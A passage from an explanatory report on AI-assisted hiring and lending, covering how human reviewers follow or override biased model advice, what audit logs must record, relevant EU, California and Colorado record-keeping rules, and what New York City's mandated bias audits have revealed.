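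Participants received no advice in the first round. In the next three, a simulated tool recommended some of the candidates. When moderately biased, the tool either matched the preference for White candidates that the researchers had measured in three real language models or reversed it. When severely biased, it recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other. The table shows how often the tool and the participants favoured White candidates.

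| Advice | Tool, high-paid jobs | People, high-paid jobs | Tool, low-paid jobs | People, low-paid jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49.3% | – | 41.4% |
| Even-handed | 50% | 48.8% | 50% | 53.7% |
| Moderately pro-White | 73.7% | 75.0% | 76.5% | 70.4% |
| Severely pro-White | 100% | 90.4% | 100% | 84.8% |
| Moderately against White | 26.3% | 25.0% | 23.5% | 22.7% |
| Severely against White | 0% | 9.3% | 0% | 13.8% |

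Participants' choices did not differ significantly from the tool's when its bias was moderate, and they slightly resisted severe bias. Even participants who called the advice poor were 44.6 percentage points less likely to favour White candidates for high-paid jobs when the tool recommended only non-White candidates.

The experiment probably overstates how closely a careful recruiter would follow the tool. Participants had little at stake, and the researchers discarded 15% of the original 2,300 rounds because participants had picked the unqualified man. The qualified candidates were also so similar that participants lost nothing by following the advice. But real shortlists also contain near-ties, and a biased tool that favors the same group in all of them can produce a large disparity even if no individual choice looks wrong.

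### Reviewers who go their own way

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, found a very different result among professionals. It recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each chose between two applicants 12 times. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums and played a game in which they could repay a loan or keep the money. Human resources staff earned more if the person they hired had done more sums, and bankers earned more if their borrower had repaid more.

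About a third of the professionals received no advice from a model. Another third saw grades from a model that used gender and nationality and favoured men and Germans. The rest saw grades from a "fair" model that left out both attributes. The researchers told the last two groups which kind of model they had, and warned those whose model used gender and nationality that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

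Participants followed even the strongest recommendations only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. They followed the discriminatory model as often as the fair one. Ignoring the advice also cost them money. Bankers with the discriminatory model got back an average of 109.8 points from a loan of 100, but would have got 119.8 by following its recommendations.

Even this weak influence affected whom participants chose. Without advice, participants picked the woman about 54% of the time when a man and a woman were otherwise alike. The fair model removed this preference. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), an earlier conference paper by the same researchers, reports that the discriminatory model turned the preference for women into a bias against them. However, the detailed analysis in the 2025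 report finds such a bias only among male participants. The discriminatory model also made participants less likely to choose Italians. The fair model did not change German participants' bias against Italians.

The researchers conclude that people accepted advice that suited their preferences and overrode advice that didn't, a pattern called selective overriding. This has some support, since the model that favoured men influenced male participants more than female ones. The report contradicts itself on nationality, stating in one place that the discriminatory model influenced Germans more and in another that it influenced Italians more. More clearly, participants' stated preferences affected their choices about equally whether they used the fair model, the discriminatory model or no model, so the fair model did not stop biased reviewers from acting on their bias.

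One group followed the advice closely and the other hardly at all, perhaps partly because the applicants in the European experiment differed in education, income and interview score, which gave participants other grounds for choosing. The participants' profession may also have mattered. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four used experts on tasks that fitted their work, while many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the answer. However, expertise does not fully protect against bias. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), people required less evidence before saying yes when they saw a recommendation, and the effect was as strong for experts as for novices.

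### How often judges override

Courts provide some of the best field evidence, because judges see a risk tool's recommendation but can ignore it. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on such tools, describes the first randomised field trial, which covered 1,891 cases. Judges who saw the tool's advice followed it 70% of the time. Their error rates in predicting reoffending did not differ significantly from those of judges without the advice, and this held across race and gender.

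Judges who follow a tool's advice 70% of the time would have made many of the same decisions without it, so the tool changed fewer than 70% of their decisions. The review finds no sign that judges rely too heavily on such tools. In Virginia, the influence of sentencing recommendations fell over time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a similar pattern in Kentucky, where judges first adjusted to a tool's recommendations and then gradually returned to their earlier practice.

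Overrides can still add bias. In Virginia, race predicted when judges departed from the advice, and the departures were associated with longer sentences for Black people. Age, marital status and employment predicted more lenient departures. An override rate is therefore hard to interpret by itself. A low rate may mean that the tool is accurate or that the reviewer isn't reading the files, and frequent overrides may be correcting bias or adding it.

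### Why one file can't reveal a disparity

Suppose a model wrongly rejects 20% of qualified applicants in group A and 30% in group B. A recruiter who sees ten qualified applicants from each group should expect two wrongful rejections from A and three from B. But if she recognises every mistake and keeps count, there is still about a 40% chance that she will see at least as many from A as from B.

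Sabadin and colleagues calculated that detecting a gap of this size takes roughly 200 cases per group. Few recruiters will see that many qualified applicants from each group for one job, and employers often divide the files among several people. The recruiters could all review their files conscientiously without any of them learning that the model treats group B worse.

Individual files give a recruiter little help in spotting bias, because the recruiter sees only one version of each résumé and a language model's stated reasons may leave out race. *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*, a Brookings article by the researchers who ran the résumé experiment, argues that merely requiring a human in the loop doesn't solve this problem.

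### When review helps

Reviewers can add most when they have relevant information that the model lacks. *Man and machine* reports a study of 62 judges in which some made better decisions than the algorithm. These judges were less likely to release defendants when the case reports described aggravating circumstances. The judges who did worse than the algorithm jailed more people with out-of-state addresses, although an address was a weak predictor of risk. Both groups had extra information, so giving reviewers the whole file helps only if they know which parts of it matter. In lending, HIIG, a Berlin research institute, considers human judgement indispensable in ambiguous cases.

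Reviewers who judge a case before seeing the advice should be less influenced by it. In one experiment in the same review, people changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after an algorithm advised them. Wilson and colleagues' participants also chose evenly between racial groups when they had no advice. That round always came first, so the experiment did not test whether an initial judgement protects against advice on the same candidates. But people who stick to their first opinion will also ignore good advice.

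Warnings and training have had mixed results. Wilson and colleagues cite an experiment with German and Turkish candidates in which people relied less on recommendations once they noticed the bias. Their own results suggest that people notice some biases more easily than others. Among participants who considered the advice unimportant, severe bias that matched racial stereotypes about jobs shifted choices by only 4 points on average, while bias in the opposite direction shifted them by 49. In the European experiment, people who were explicitly warned about the discriminatory model did not follow it less than the fair one.

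Wilson and colleagues also had some participants take an implicit association test before reading the résumés. The test measures how quickly people link racial groups with high or low status. Preference for Black candidates in high-paid jobs was 13 points higher among participants who took it first, but no pairwise comparison between conditions was statistically significant. The difference was also not limited to rounds with biased advice, so it is weak evidence that the test helps people resist a biased tool.

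#### A second look at rejections

An employer can have someone reconsider everyone the model turns away. The hypothetical model rejects 50 people from group A, of whom 10 are qualified, and 68 from group B, of whom 4 are qualified. Suppose a recruiter reviews them without knowing the model's scores. She accepts 80% of the qualified people and 20% of the others, the same rates as the model, and her mistakes are independent of the model's. She would add about 16 people from each group, bringing the total accepted to 66 from A and 48 from B. This raises the impact ratio from 0.64 to 0.73. The number of qualified people turned away would fall from 14 to about 3.

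Having a recruiter review the model's rejections also sends about 21 more unqualified people to interview. The benefit depends on the recruiter and the model making independent mistakes. A recruiter who knows that the model rejected every file in the pile may simply agree with it, and one who shares the model's bias will miss the same people.

#### Showing reviewers the totals

A reviewer can't see a group disparity from individual cases, but the deployer can show it to her. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 48 members of the US public, who decided whether to grant parole in made-up cases based on the COMPAS data. Each person made 8 decisions alone, 16 with a recommendation, and 32 with a recommendation and a chart of the model's overall racial bias. The researchers simulated both the recommendations and the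 charts, and balanced the recommendations to favour neither race.

For each participant, the researchers calculated the absolute difference between the percentages of Black and White candidates denied parole. This difference averaged 27.1 percentage points when participants decided unaided, 18.8 when they saw recommendations, and 14.4 when they also saw the chart. The researchers conclude that the chart made decisions fairer.

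But a difference measured this way shrinks as people make more decisions, because chance affects it less. Someone who tossed a coin for every case would have an average gap of 27.3 points over 8 decisions, 19.6 over 16 and 14.0 over 32, almost exactly the reported figures. The researchers say that a simulation before the study found no significant effect from the unequal numbers of questions. Even so, with so close a match, the racial gap in denials is not good evidence that the chart worked. A fairer test would give each condition the same number of cases.

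### Making review more than a signature

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends telling reviewers plainly that they may override the system, training them on cases where it is known to be wrong, and showing them its confidence, main reasons and limits when they decide. Overriding should also not hurt a reviewer's career, which it will if managers judge staff by how many files they clear. The professionals Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed asked for clearer guidance on when to override. They also tended to put their employer's interests above their own view of fairness, so an employer that wants them to object to unfair recommendations has to tell them.

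Someone other than the reviewer should monitor the overall results. The employer can calculate the impact ratio for the model's recommendations and again for the final decisions. If the ratio falls from 0.64 before review to 0.55 after it, the reviewers are widening the gap. Gaudeul and colleagues also suggest checking overrides for bias and telling reviewers how their decisions turned out. Requiring a reason for each override makes overrides easier to check, but it also makes agreeing with the model the quicker option unless agreement requires a short reason too.

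The employer can also test the reviewers directly by having them judge a random sample of files without the model's recommendation and comparing those decisions with the ones they make when they see it. Another test is to add files with a recommendation known to be wrong, such as rejecting a well-qualified applicant, and vary the names to signal different groups. If reviewers approve most of these mistakes, or catch them more often for one group than for another, the employer can't count on them to correct the model's bias.

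## What must be recorded so that a decision can be checked later?

Suppose the hypothetical employer rejects an applicant, and eight months later she asks why. By then the vendor may have updated the model, someone may have edited the prompt, and the recruiter who approved the rejection will have handled hundreds of other applications. The employer can answer only from what its systems stored when it rejected her.

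In this example, a language model scores each résumé, software compares the score with a cut-off, and a recruiter confirms or overrides the result. The audit trail would need to hold the following.

| Record | What the employer can't establish without it |
|---|---|
| Application as the system received it | Whether software lost or misread part of the file |
| Model version, settings and full prompt | Which criteria and instructions applied to her |
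| Documents the system retrieved | Whether it compared her with the right job description |
| Score and cut-off | How close she came, and whether the rule was applied correctly |
| Guardrail results | Whether a filter blocked or altered her text |
| Calls to other programs, with their replies | Whether an outside service, such as a licence check, returned an error |
| Recruiter's identity, action and reason | Whether a person changed the result or only confirmed it |
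| Time of each step and final outcome | What happened in what order, and what the employer told her |

In *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty*, Solozobov (2026) proposes a similar list and points out that many logs hold enough information to reproduce a decision but not to judge whether it was appropriate. In one example, a payment gets a fraud score of 0.72, just below the 0.75 that triggers a review, and later turns out to be fraudulent. The score may have been wrong, or the threshold may have been too high for that kind of payment. To tell which, an investigator needs the score, the threshold and the reason that threshold was chosen.

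### Explaining, repeating and counting decisions

To explain the rejection, the employer needs the stored score, the cut-off, the criteria and the recruiter's reason, but doesn't have to run the model again. The model's written reasoning is worth keeping, but it may leave out what influenced the answer.

To run the decision again, the employer also needs the same model, settings, prompt and documents. It could then submit the applicant's file under a different name, or correct a wrong employment date, and see whether she would have passed.

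Calculating selection rates for groups requires less detail about each case than explaining or repeating a single decision, but the records must cover every applicant, including those a filter blocked before the model scored them. The employer must also know or estimate each applicant's group, which it doesn't need to do for a single decision.

If the employer interviews only the top 10%, the applicant's result also depends on everyone else's scores. An employer that stores only "rejected" can't show who ranked above her. *Brain API* (2026) compared an ordinary log, which records whether a system admitted or rejected one proposed action, with a fuller record that includes the alternatives and their ranking. Of six questions an auditor might ask, the auditor could answer two using the ordinary log and all six using the fuller record. The researchers chose the questions and designed the fuller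 record, so the perfect score is unsurprising.

### Why running it again can give a different answer

By the time a decision is checked, the vendor may have replaced the model without changing its name, or withdrawn the old version. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), a compliance checklist for the EU's AI Act, includes a question on whether the logs record each call to an outside model, the model's reply and its version, but a deployer can record only the version the vendor discloses. Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* will require vendors to tell deployers about updates likely to materially affect a system's outputs, but not to keep the old model available.

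Another obstacle is that language models usually choose each word partly at random, so the same file can get different answers. If the model accepts this applicant's file in 30% of runs, a single repeat will contradict the original rejection 30% of the time even though nothing has changed. Running the file 20 or 50 times gives a better estimate of how often the model accepts it, and may show that her rejection was largely a matter of luck. Vendors often let customers reduce this randomness, but small differences in how their hardware does the arithmetic can still change an answer.

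If the system looked up a professional licence or a web page, the employer also needs a copy of what it found, because the source may have changed since. Solozobov adds that decisions are harder to recover when a model keeps learning after launch or when a database can't show its earlier values.

For these reasons, an employer should save the original output even if it expects it can repeat the decision. Once the old model is gone, that output is the only direct evidence of what the model did.

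### What agents add

An AI agent may search for candidates, contact them, check their qualifications and rank them, using systems that belong to several companies. Suppose the employer's agent asks a vendor's agent for 50 candidates, and the vendor's agent drops everyone with a gap in employment. The employer's log will list the 50 candidates but not the people the vendor's agent dropped.

Solozobov identifies three problems with checking agents' decisions: no single step contains the whole decision, the evidence sits in separate logs, and it may be unclear who was responsible for a step that one agent delegated to another. In Solozobov's comparison of system designs, simple rule engines can supply five of six categories of evidence because of how they are built, while agents can't fully supply any. The comparison is based on analysis rather than tests of working systems, and a carefully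 built agent might do better.

One remedy is to give each task an identifier that every system records in its log, along with who authorised each step and within what limits. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) assigns the job of keeping these records coherent to whoever runs the orchestration layer, the software that hands out tasks to agents and collects their results. It also recommends recording plans an agent considered and rejected.

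*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls miss failures in how people and AI divide the work. For example, a log may show that a recruiter clicked "approve" but not whether anyone had told her to check the ranking.

### How to make later changes visible

The employer holds the log, and once the applicant complains it may have a motive to alter it. A hash chain makes such changes detectable. A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a piece of data. Changing even one character of the data produces a different code, and for a good hash function nobody knows a practical way to find other data with the same code. Each log entry includes the hash of the entry before it:

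hash of entry *i* = H(hash of entry *i* − 1, followed by the content of entry *i*)

Here is a chain of three entries, with invented four-character codes in place of the much longer real ones.

| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Application received | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | Score 0.52, cut-off 0.50 | 7c1e | b09a |
| 3 | Recruiter rejects applicant | b09a | 4d52 |

The applicant passed the model's cut-off, but the recruiter rejected her. Suppose someone later changes her score to 0.42 to make it look as if the model had rejected her. The hash of entry 2 becomes e713, which doesn't match the b09a stored in entry 3. Someone who controls the whole log could recalculate entry 3 and everything after it, so the employer should regularly send the latest hash to an outsider, such as an auditor. The recalculated hashes won't match the outsider's copy.

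A valid chain doesn't prove that its entries were true. If the software recorded the wrong score, the chain will preserve that mistake. It also doesn't prove that the log is complete, because a chain is still valid when its newest entries are missing.

Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, tested how often log entries go missing when equipment fails. The system decides whether an AI agent may carry out an action, and must save each decision before it answers. Shaw sent it 155,946 requests while causing crashes, network failures, full disks and other faults, and found every decision the client had received in the log. Shaw then changed a setting so that the database confirmed entries before they were safely on disk. Over five runs, crashes erased seven decisions that the client had already received, and every chain still passed verification.

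The log also contained 287 decisions for requests that never got an answer, and another 4,548 that arrived after the client had stopped waiting. An entry therefore shows that the system made a decision, but not that anyone acted on it. Saving first also slows the system. On one laptop, it handled a median of 58.5 decisions a second for a single customer with acceptable delays, which is far more than an employer needs for hiring but might be too few for a large payment company. The guarantee also depends on configuration. By default, the product lets an action go ahead when the decision service is unavailable and leaves a note that it did so.

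### Proving a result without showing the model

An auditor may want to confirm that the approved model produced the applicant's score, while the vendor refuses to reveal the model. A zero-knowledge proof could satisfy both, because it convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The vendor first commits to a particular model by publishing a kind of digital fingerprint of it. It then proves that

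C(x, w) = y

where C is the calculation, x is the applicant's file, w is the secret set of model parameters and y is the score. The auditor can check the proof without seeing w. This would catch a vendor that showed auditors one model and ran another on applicants, much as Volkswagen's cars behaved differently during emissions tests.

In *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues (2025) propose a framework for adding such proofs to the development and running of AI systems. They tested it on models for tabular data, the kind used in credit scoring, and on versions of MobileNet-v2, a small image classifier. They conclude that full proofs suit audits on request. A company that handles a constant stream of decisions could instead prove a random sample of them, which takes much less computation but gives only statistical assurance.

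Language models are much larger than the models in these tests. Researchers have built proofs for some of them. Scaramuzza and colleagues cite a method that relies on spot checks and needs less computation, but even that took 22.1 seconds on Llama-2-7B, apparently for each token (a word or part of a word). Zero-knowledge auditing of a modern hiring assistant is therefore still a proposal. Even if it needed little computation, it would prove only that the vendor did the calculation correctly. The résumé could still be wrong and the model could still be biased.

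The same mathematics can help check whether selection rates or error rates are equal across groups. Scaramuzza and colleagues describe a system in which participants submit encrypted entries, and anyone can then verify whether the rates are equal without seeing the data or the model. It has handled more than 1,000 participants.

### What the law requires organisations to keep

| | EU AI Act | California employment rules | Colorado Senate Bill 26-189 |
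|---|---|---|---|
| Who keeps records | Vendors and deployers of high-risk systems | Employers and other covered organisations | Vendors and deployers |
| What they keep | Automatic logs under their control | Applications, selection criteria and data from automated systems | Records reasonably necessary to show compliance |
| Minimum period | 6 months | 4 years | 3 years |
| Applies from | 2 December 2027 for hiring and credit | 1 October 2025 | 1 January 2027 |

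Under the EU's AI Act, high-risk systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The European Commission's *Article 12* describes the purposes of these logs, such as identifying risks, but lists minimum contents only for certain biometric systems. A hiring tool's logs could therefore omit the full prompt or the cut-off if the rest was enough to trace how the tool worked. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to keep logs for at least six months, and *Article 19*, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires the same of vendors. The Slovenian regulator AKOS confirms the postponed start date of 2027.

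If an employer keeps records for only six months, an applicant who asks about a decision after eight months will be too late. She could argue that a hiring tool needs a longer period, because the Act requires one "appropriate to the intended purpose" of the system. But an employer that deleted everything after six months would at least have met the stated minimum.

California's rules are more useful to her. The California Civil Rights Council's *Civil Rights Council Secures Approval for Regulations to Protect Against Employment Discrimination* (2025) confirms the four-year period. The Council's *Final Unmodified Text of Proposed Employment Regulations Regarding Automated-Decision Systems* (2025), published before the final approval, defines the data broadly to include anything that goes into or comes out of the system, and data used to customise it for a particular employer. Her application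 and score clearly qualify, and the prompt probably does too, since employers must also keep their selection criteria.

Colorado's three-year retention period runs from the date of the decision. Under the statute, a deployer's records "may include" version identifiers, changelogs and notes on changes made to reduce risks, but the statute doesn't mention scores, cut-offs or prompts. A rejected applicant can ask for the tool's name, version number and developer, and for the types and sources of personal data it used. A pending legal challenge by the AI company xAI could delay the statute's start date, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

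Storing a record also doesn't mean the person affected can see it. *Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) defines accountability as the power of an outside body to demand information, discuss it and impose sanctions. If the applicant can't get the log herself, it helps her only when a regulator or a court can get it.

### Privacy and missing demographic data

A complete audit trail is also a store of sensitive information. Job applications can mention illnesses, pregnancies or religious activities, and they are exposed to theft and misuse for as long as the employer keeps them. EU data protection law requires organisations to limit personal data to what they need. Deployers who follow the recruitment checklist decide whether to log full content or only metadata, such as times and version numbers, and who may read or export the logs.

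Metadata alone isn't enough to explain a rejection. A sensible compromise is to encrypt the full file, open it only for complaints and audits, and delete it when the retention period ends. If the file is part of a hash chain, deleting it will break the chain. The employer can avoid this by keeping the file elsewhere and putting only its hash in the chain, with random data added before hashing so that nobody can work out the contents by guessing.

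Group rates create a sharper conflict because they depend on some of the most sensitive data. California requires employers to keep data on each applicant's race, sex and national origin, for record-keeping only. If employers collect this data on a form, the form must be separate or detachable from the application. Employers are allowed to keep statistical summaries instead of the original forms, but they may then be unable to recalculate the impact ratio for a different cut-off or stage of hiring.

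EU law gives special protection to data on ethnicity, religion and health, but not to data on sex or age. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) allows deployers of high-risk systems to use specially protected data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, but doesn't oblige them to look for bias. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 4a AI Act* requires them to establish first that other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough, and to record why they needed the protected data. Californian employers must hold data on race that European employers may use only exceptionally, so many European employers will probably never be able to calculate an impact ratio by ethnicity.

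#### Estimating a person's group

An organisation without this data can estimate it. The method that US lenders use for race combines a person's surname and address:

P(group | surname, area) ∝ P(group | surname) × P(area | group)

Suppose 40% of people with a borrower's surname are Black and 60% are White, and a Black person is three times as likely as a White person to live in the borrower's area. The odds are 0.4 × 3 to 0.6 × 1, or 2 to 1, so the method gives a 67% chance that the borrower is Black. It assumes that, within each group, surnames are unrelated to where people live. It can also be inaccurate for people who take a spouse's surname.

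Random errors make a disparity look smaller. The employer's model has selection rates of 50% for group A and 32% for group B, an impact ratio of 0.64. Suppose an estimate puts 30 people from each group into the other one, regardless of whether the model selected them:

estimated rate for A = 0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 32% = 44.6%

estimated rate for B = 0.7 × 32% + 0.3 × 50% = 37.4%

The impact ratio rises to 0.84, so a model that fails the four-fifths rule appears to pass it.

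Other errors can exaggerate a disparity. Suppose the method tends to classify Black borrowers in wealthy, mostly White areas as White, and the lender approves these borrowers more often than other Black borrowers. Their approvals will count towards the White group, and the approval rate for Black borrowers will look lower than it is.

An organisation can measure these errors by asking a sample of people to state their group and comparing the answers with its estimates. The check is less reliable if the people who answer differ from those who don't. A paired test doesn't need these estimates, but it can't replace group rates as a measure of disparate impact.

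### How complete are real logs?

Evidence suggests that many systems record too little about live decisions. *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026) describes a study of 110 open-source machine-learning applications, in which training code contained the most logging instructions and deployment code the fewest. Companies' private systems may differ, and a single instruction can record a great deal, but developers seem to focus most on the stage before a system affects real people.

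*Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (2026) examined more than 25 formats for recording automated decisions and found none that covered the context, logic, links to other systems, quality, human overrides and timing together. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) reviewed 90 studies in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* and concluded that even detailed logs may not provide enough evidence for the claims people base on them. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) attributes the problem to the common practice of labelling ordinary software logs as audit records. Developers write those logs to fix faults, and nothing guarantees that they are complete.

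Records can only be checked if someone can find them. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that most mid-sized companies have retention policies but often can't prove that the policies cover their AI systems or that someone knows how to retrieve the logs. This is a practitioner's assessment, and better evidence is scarce. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) calls for studies of how auditors and regulators use such records.

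A deployer can test its records by trying to reconstruct a random sample of past decisions. If it can reconstruct all 60 decisions in a sample, it can be 95% confident that it would fail on fewer than 5% of the rest. It should draw the sample from the rejection letters it sent rather than from the log, because a sample from the log would leave out any decision missing from the log.

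## What have legally required bias audits found?

Employers with good records can calculate how often their hiring software selects people from each group. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, requires them to publish those rates. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) describes the city as the first jurisdiction to require bias audits of commercial AI systems. A bias audit is a structured test of a system's outcomes across protected groups, done by or for someone who must report the result. Researchers have since collected the published audits, and state officials have checked how the city enforces the law, so the law offers the best evidence on what compulsory audits achieve.

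### What Local Law 144 requires

Under City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) and the rule that the city adopted in 2023, an employer may not use an automated employment decision tool to screen applicants, or employees seeking promotion, unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The tool must use machine learning, statistics or AI to produce a simple output, such as a score, a recommendation or a ranking. It also has to play a large enough part in the decision, which means that the employer does at least one of the following:

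- relies on the output alone
- gives the output more weight than any other factor
- uses the output to overrule a conclusion based on other factors, including a person's judgement.

Suppose an employer combines a model's score with a recruiter's assessment. If the score counts for 51% of the result, the law applies, but at 50% it applies only if the score can override the recruiter's assessment. Wright and colleagues point out that two employers with identical software can therefore have different duties. Each employer decides for itself whether the law covers its tool, and it doesn't have to register the tool or explain to the city why it thinks the law doesn't apply. The law puts no duties on the vendor.

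The auditor calculates a selection rate and an impact ratio for each sex, each race or ethnicity, and each combination of the two, such as Hispanic women. For scoring tools, the rate is the share of the group that scored above the median. The auditor may leave out the ratio for a group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but the summary must still give the group's size and rate. It must also state how many people the auditor excluded because their sex or race was unknown. The law does not require figures for age or disability.

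The employer then posts a summary in the jobs section of its website. The summary includes the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group, and the rates and ratios. The employer must also give applicants who live in the city at least ten business days' notice that it will use the tool. Applicants can ask for a different selection process, but the employer doesn't have to offer one.

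The city's rule does not forbid any audit result. It includes a worked example of a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit", in which Asian women have an impact ratio of 0.33, and attaches no consequence to that ratio. The hypothetical employer could publish its ratio of 0.64 and keep using the same model, although other laws against discrimination would still apply. According to Wright and colleagues, the reasoning is that job seekers who can read the results can avoid employers with biased tools, which gives employers and vendors a reason to make the tools fairer.

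### Why so few audits are public

That reasoning depends on job seekers being able to find the audits. About five months after the law took effect, 155 students working with Wright and colleagues acted as job seekers and searched the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices to applicants from 13 (3%).

Around the same time, Maurer (2024) wrote in *New York City AI Law Is a Bust* that employers appeared to be largely ignoring the law. The students' search can't confirm that, because an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the law required one. Wright and colleagues call this null compliance and list seven possible explanations for it. The second column below shows how the text of the law applies to each.

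| Why a search might find nothing | Has the employer broken the law? |
|---|---|
| It uses no automated tool | No |
| It uses a tool and hasn't heard of the law | Yes, if the law covers the tool |
| It has decided that the law doesn't cover its tool | Only if that decision is wrong |
| It is still looking for an auditor | Yes, if it is already using the tool |
| It has an audit but keeps the results private | Yes, if it is using the tool |
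| It sends notices to applicants by email or post | No, but the audit summary must still be online |
| It posted the audit where few people would find it | Possibly, because the posting must be "clear and conspicuous" |

Some employers may also have no audit to post because they stopped using such tools. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that the law had led some employers to avoid the tools altogether, even though the city wasn't enforcing it.

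Employers that use a covered tool have a financial reason not to publish their audits, because a discrimination lawsuit can cost much more than the penalties, and a published ratio of 0.64 gives a plaintiff initial evidence. The penalty is at most $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and every day of use counts separately. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year, which is $1,500 a day. Each failure to notify an applicant is also a separate violation, so a large employer could in principle owe more. No federal body has promised to protect employers that publish audits under a local law. An employer that expects bad results may therefore prefer not to commission an audit.

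### What the published audits report

Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit published between July 2023 and early November 2024. The city keeps no central list, so they searched employers' careers pages, auditors' websites and other researchers' lists. They found 44 reports from 31 organisations. These contained 116 audits, counting the results for one tool and one type of job as one audit. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had posted an audit. According to an industry survey, more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, though the law wouldn't cover all of that software.

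In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8, the four-fifths threshold. In Wright and colleagues' smaller sample, 96% of the 386 ratios were above 0.8. This second result looks much better largely because it counts individual ratios rather than audits. The 386 ratios came from 13 distinct reports, or about 30 per report. If 4% of ratios are low, a report with 30 of them will contain 1.2 low ones on average.

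All the low ratios that Gerchick and colleagues found came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together, and none came from comparing all men with all women. In 41% of these, a group of non-White applicants had a rate less than four-fifths that of a group of White applicants. The other 59% showed no clear pattern in which group did worse. Some of the low ratios probably reflect chance, especially in small groups.

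Many audits also departed from the law's formula, which divides each group's selection rate by that of the most selected group. Under this formula, no impact ratio can exceed 1, but 54% of audits contained at least one that did. In most of these audits, the auditor had combined the data in a way that sometimes made a different group the point of comparison. This can hide a disparity. If three groups have selection rates of 0.60, 0.50 and 0.45, the third group's ratio should be 0.45 ÷ 0.60 = 0.75, but dividing by the second group's rate raises it to 0.90.

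A low ratio doesn't by itself prove discrimination. The 53% figure is also not an estimate of the share of all New York hiring tools with low ratios, because employers largely decided whether to publish their results. If those with the worst results didn't publish, the true share is higher.

Many reports also lacked basic facts. The law requires employers to disclose when they first used the tool, but Gerchick and colleagues couldn't find this date in 86% of audits. In 62% they couldn't tell which job the tool was for, though the law doesn't require employers to state this. They found a 2024 follow-up to only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Employers often posted the new audit at the old web address, which erased the earlier results.

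### Audits based on other employers' applicants

An audit on an employer's website may cover other employers' applicants, because the rule lets an auditor pool records from several employers that use the same tool. An employer can rely on a pooled audit if it gave the auditor its own records or has never used the tool.

Pooling can make a large disparity disappear. Suppose the auditor combines the hypothetical employer's results (50 of 100 selected from group A, 32 of 100 from group B) with records from bigger employers, which selected 2,500 of 5,000 applicants from group A and 2,400 of 5,000 from group B:

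rate for A = (50 + 2,500) ÷ 5,100 = 50.0%

rate for B = (32 + 2,400) ÷ 5,100 = 47.7%

The published impact ratio would be 0.95, while the employer's own ratio is 0.64. This gap matters because employers set different cut-offs for the same tool, so one may have a large disparity where another has none. Gerchick and colleagues found that readers often could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the audit.

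They also noticed identical results in reports from different companies. Those posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington on tools from the vendor HireVue seemed to share some of the same underlying analysis. Pooled data could explain this, but the reason wasn't clear from the reports.

About 75% of the reports used historical data, meaning records of real applicants whom the tool had assessed. Another 16% used what the law calls test data, and Gerchick and colleagues couldn't identify the type in the remaining 9%. The rule allows test data only when there are too few real records for a statistically significant audit, and the summary must explain how the auditor obtained it. The rule sets no standards for the test data itself.

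In some cases the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function in Python. About half of every group will then score above the median, and the impact ratios will all be close to 1, whatever the real tool does. Other test data produced exactly the same selection rate for every group.

Vendors and auditors nevertheless drew confident conclusions. One audit based only on test data came with a dashboard that showed every result in green, for "clear". One auditor stated whether each tool had "passed" various standards, even when most applicants' race or sex was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which this auditor had failed a tool.

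### What missing demographic data can hide

Applicants don't have to state their race or sex, and many don't. In 83% of the audits, the auditor reported that this information was missing for some of the people the tool assessed. In several audits, it was missing for far more people than had given it. Auditors leave these people out of the ratios, so the published ratios describe only applicants who answered.

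Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far the missing answers could change the results. Suppose an auditor knows that *a* applicants belong to a group and that the tool selected *s* of them, while *x* other applicants have no recorded group. If all *x* belong to the group, its true selection rate must lie between two limits:

s ÷ (a + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x) ÷ (a + x)

A group's selection rate is lowest if the tool rejected all the unknown applicants and highest if it selected them all. Dividing these two rates by the most selected group's rate gives a range for the impact ratio.

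Take a group with 200 known applicants, of whom the tool selected 90. Its selection rate is 0.45. If the most selected group's rate is 0.50, the published impact ratio is 0.90, comfortably above four-fifths. Now suppose another 100 applicants have no recorded group:

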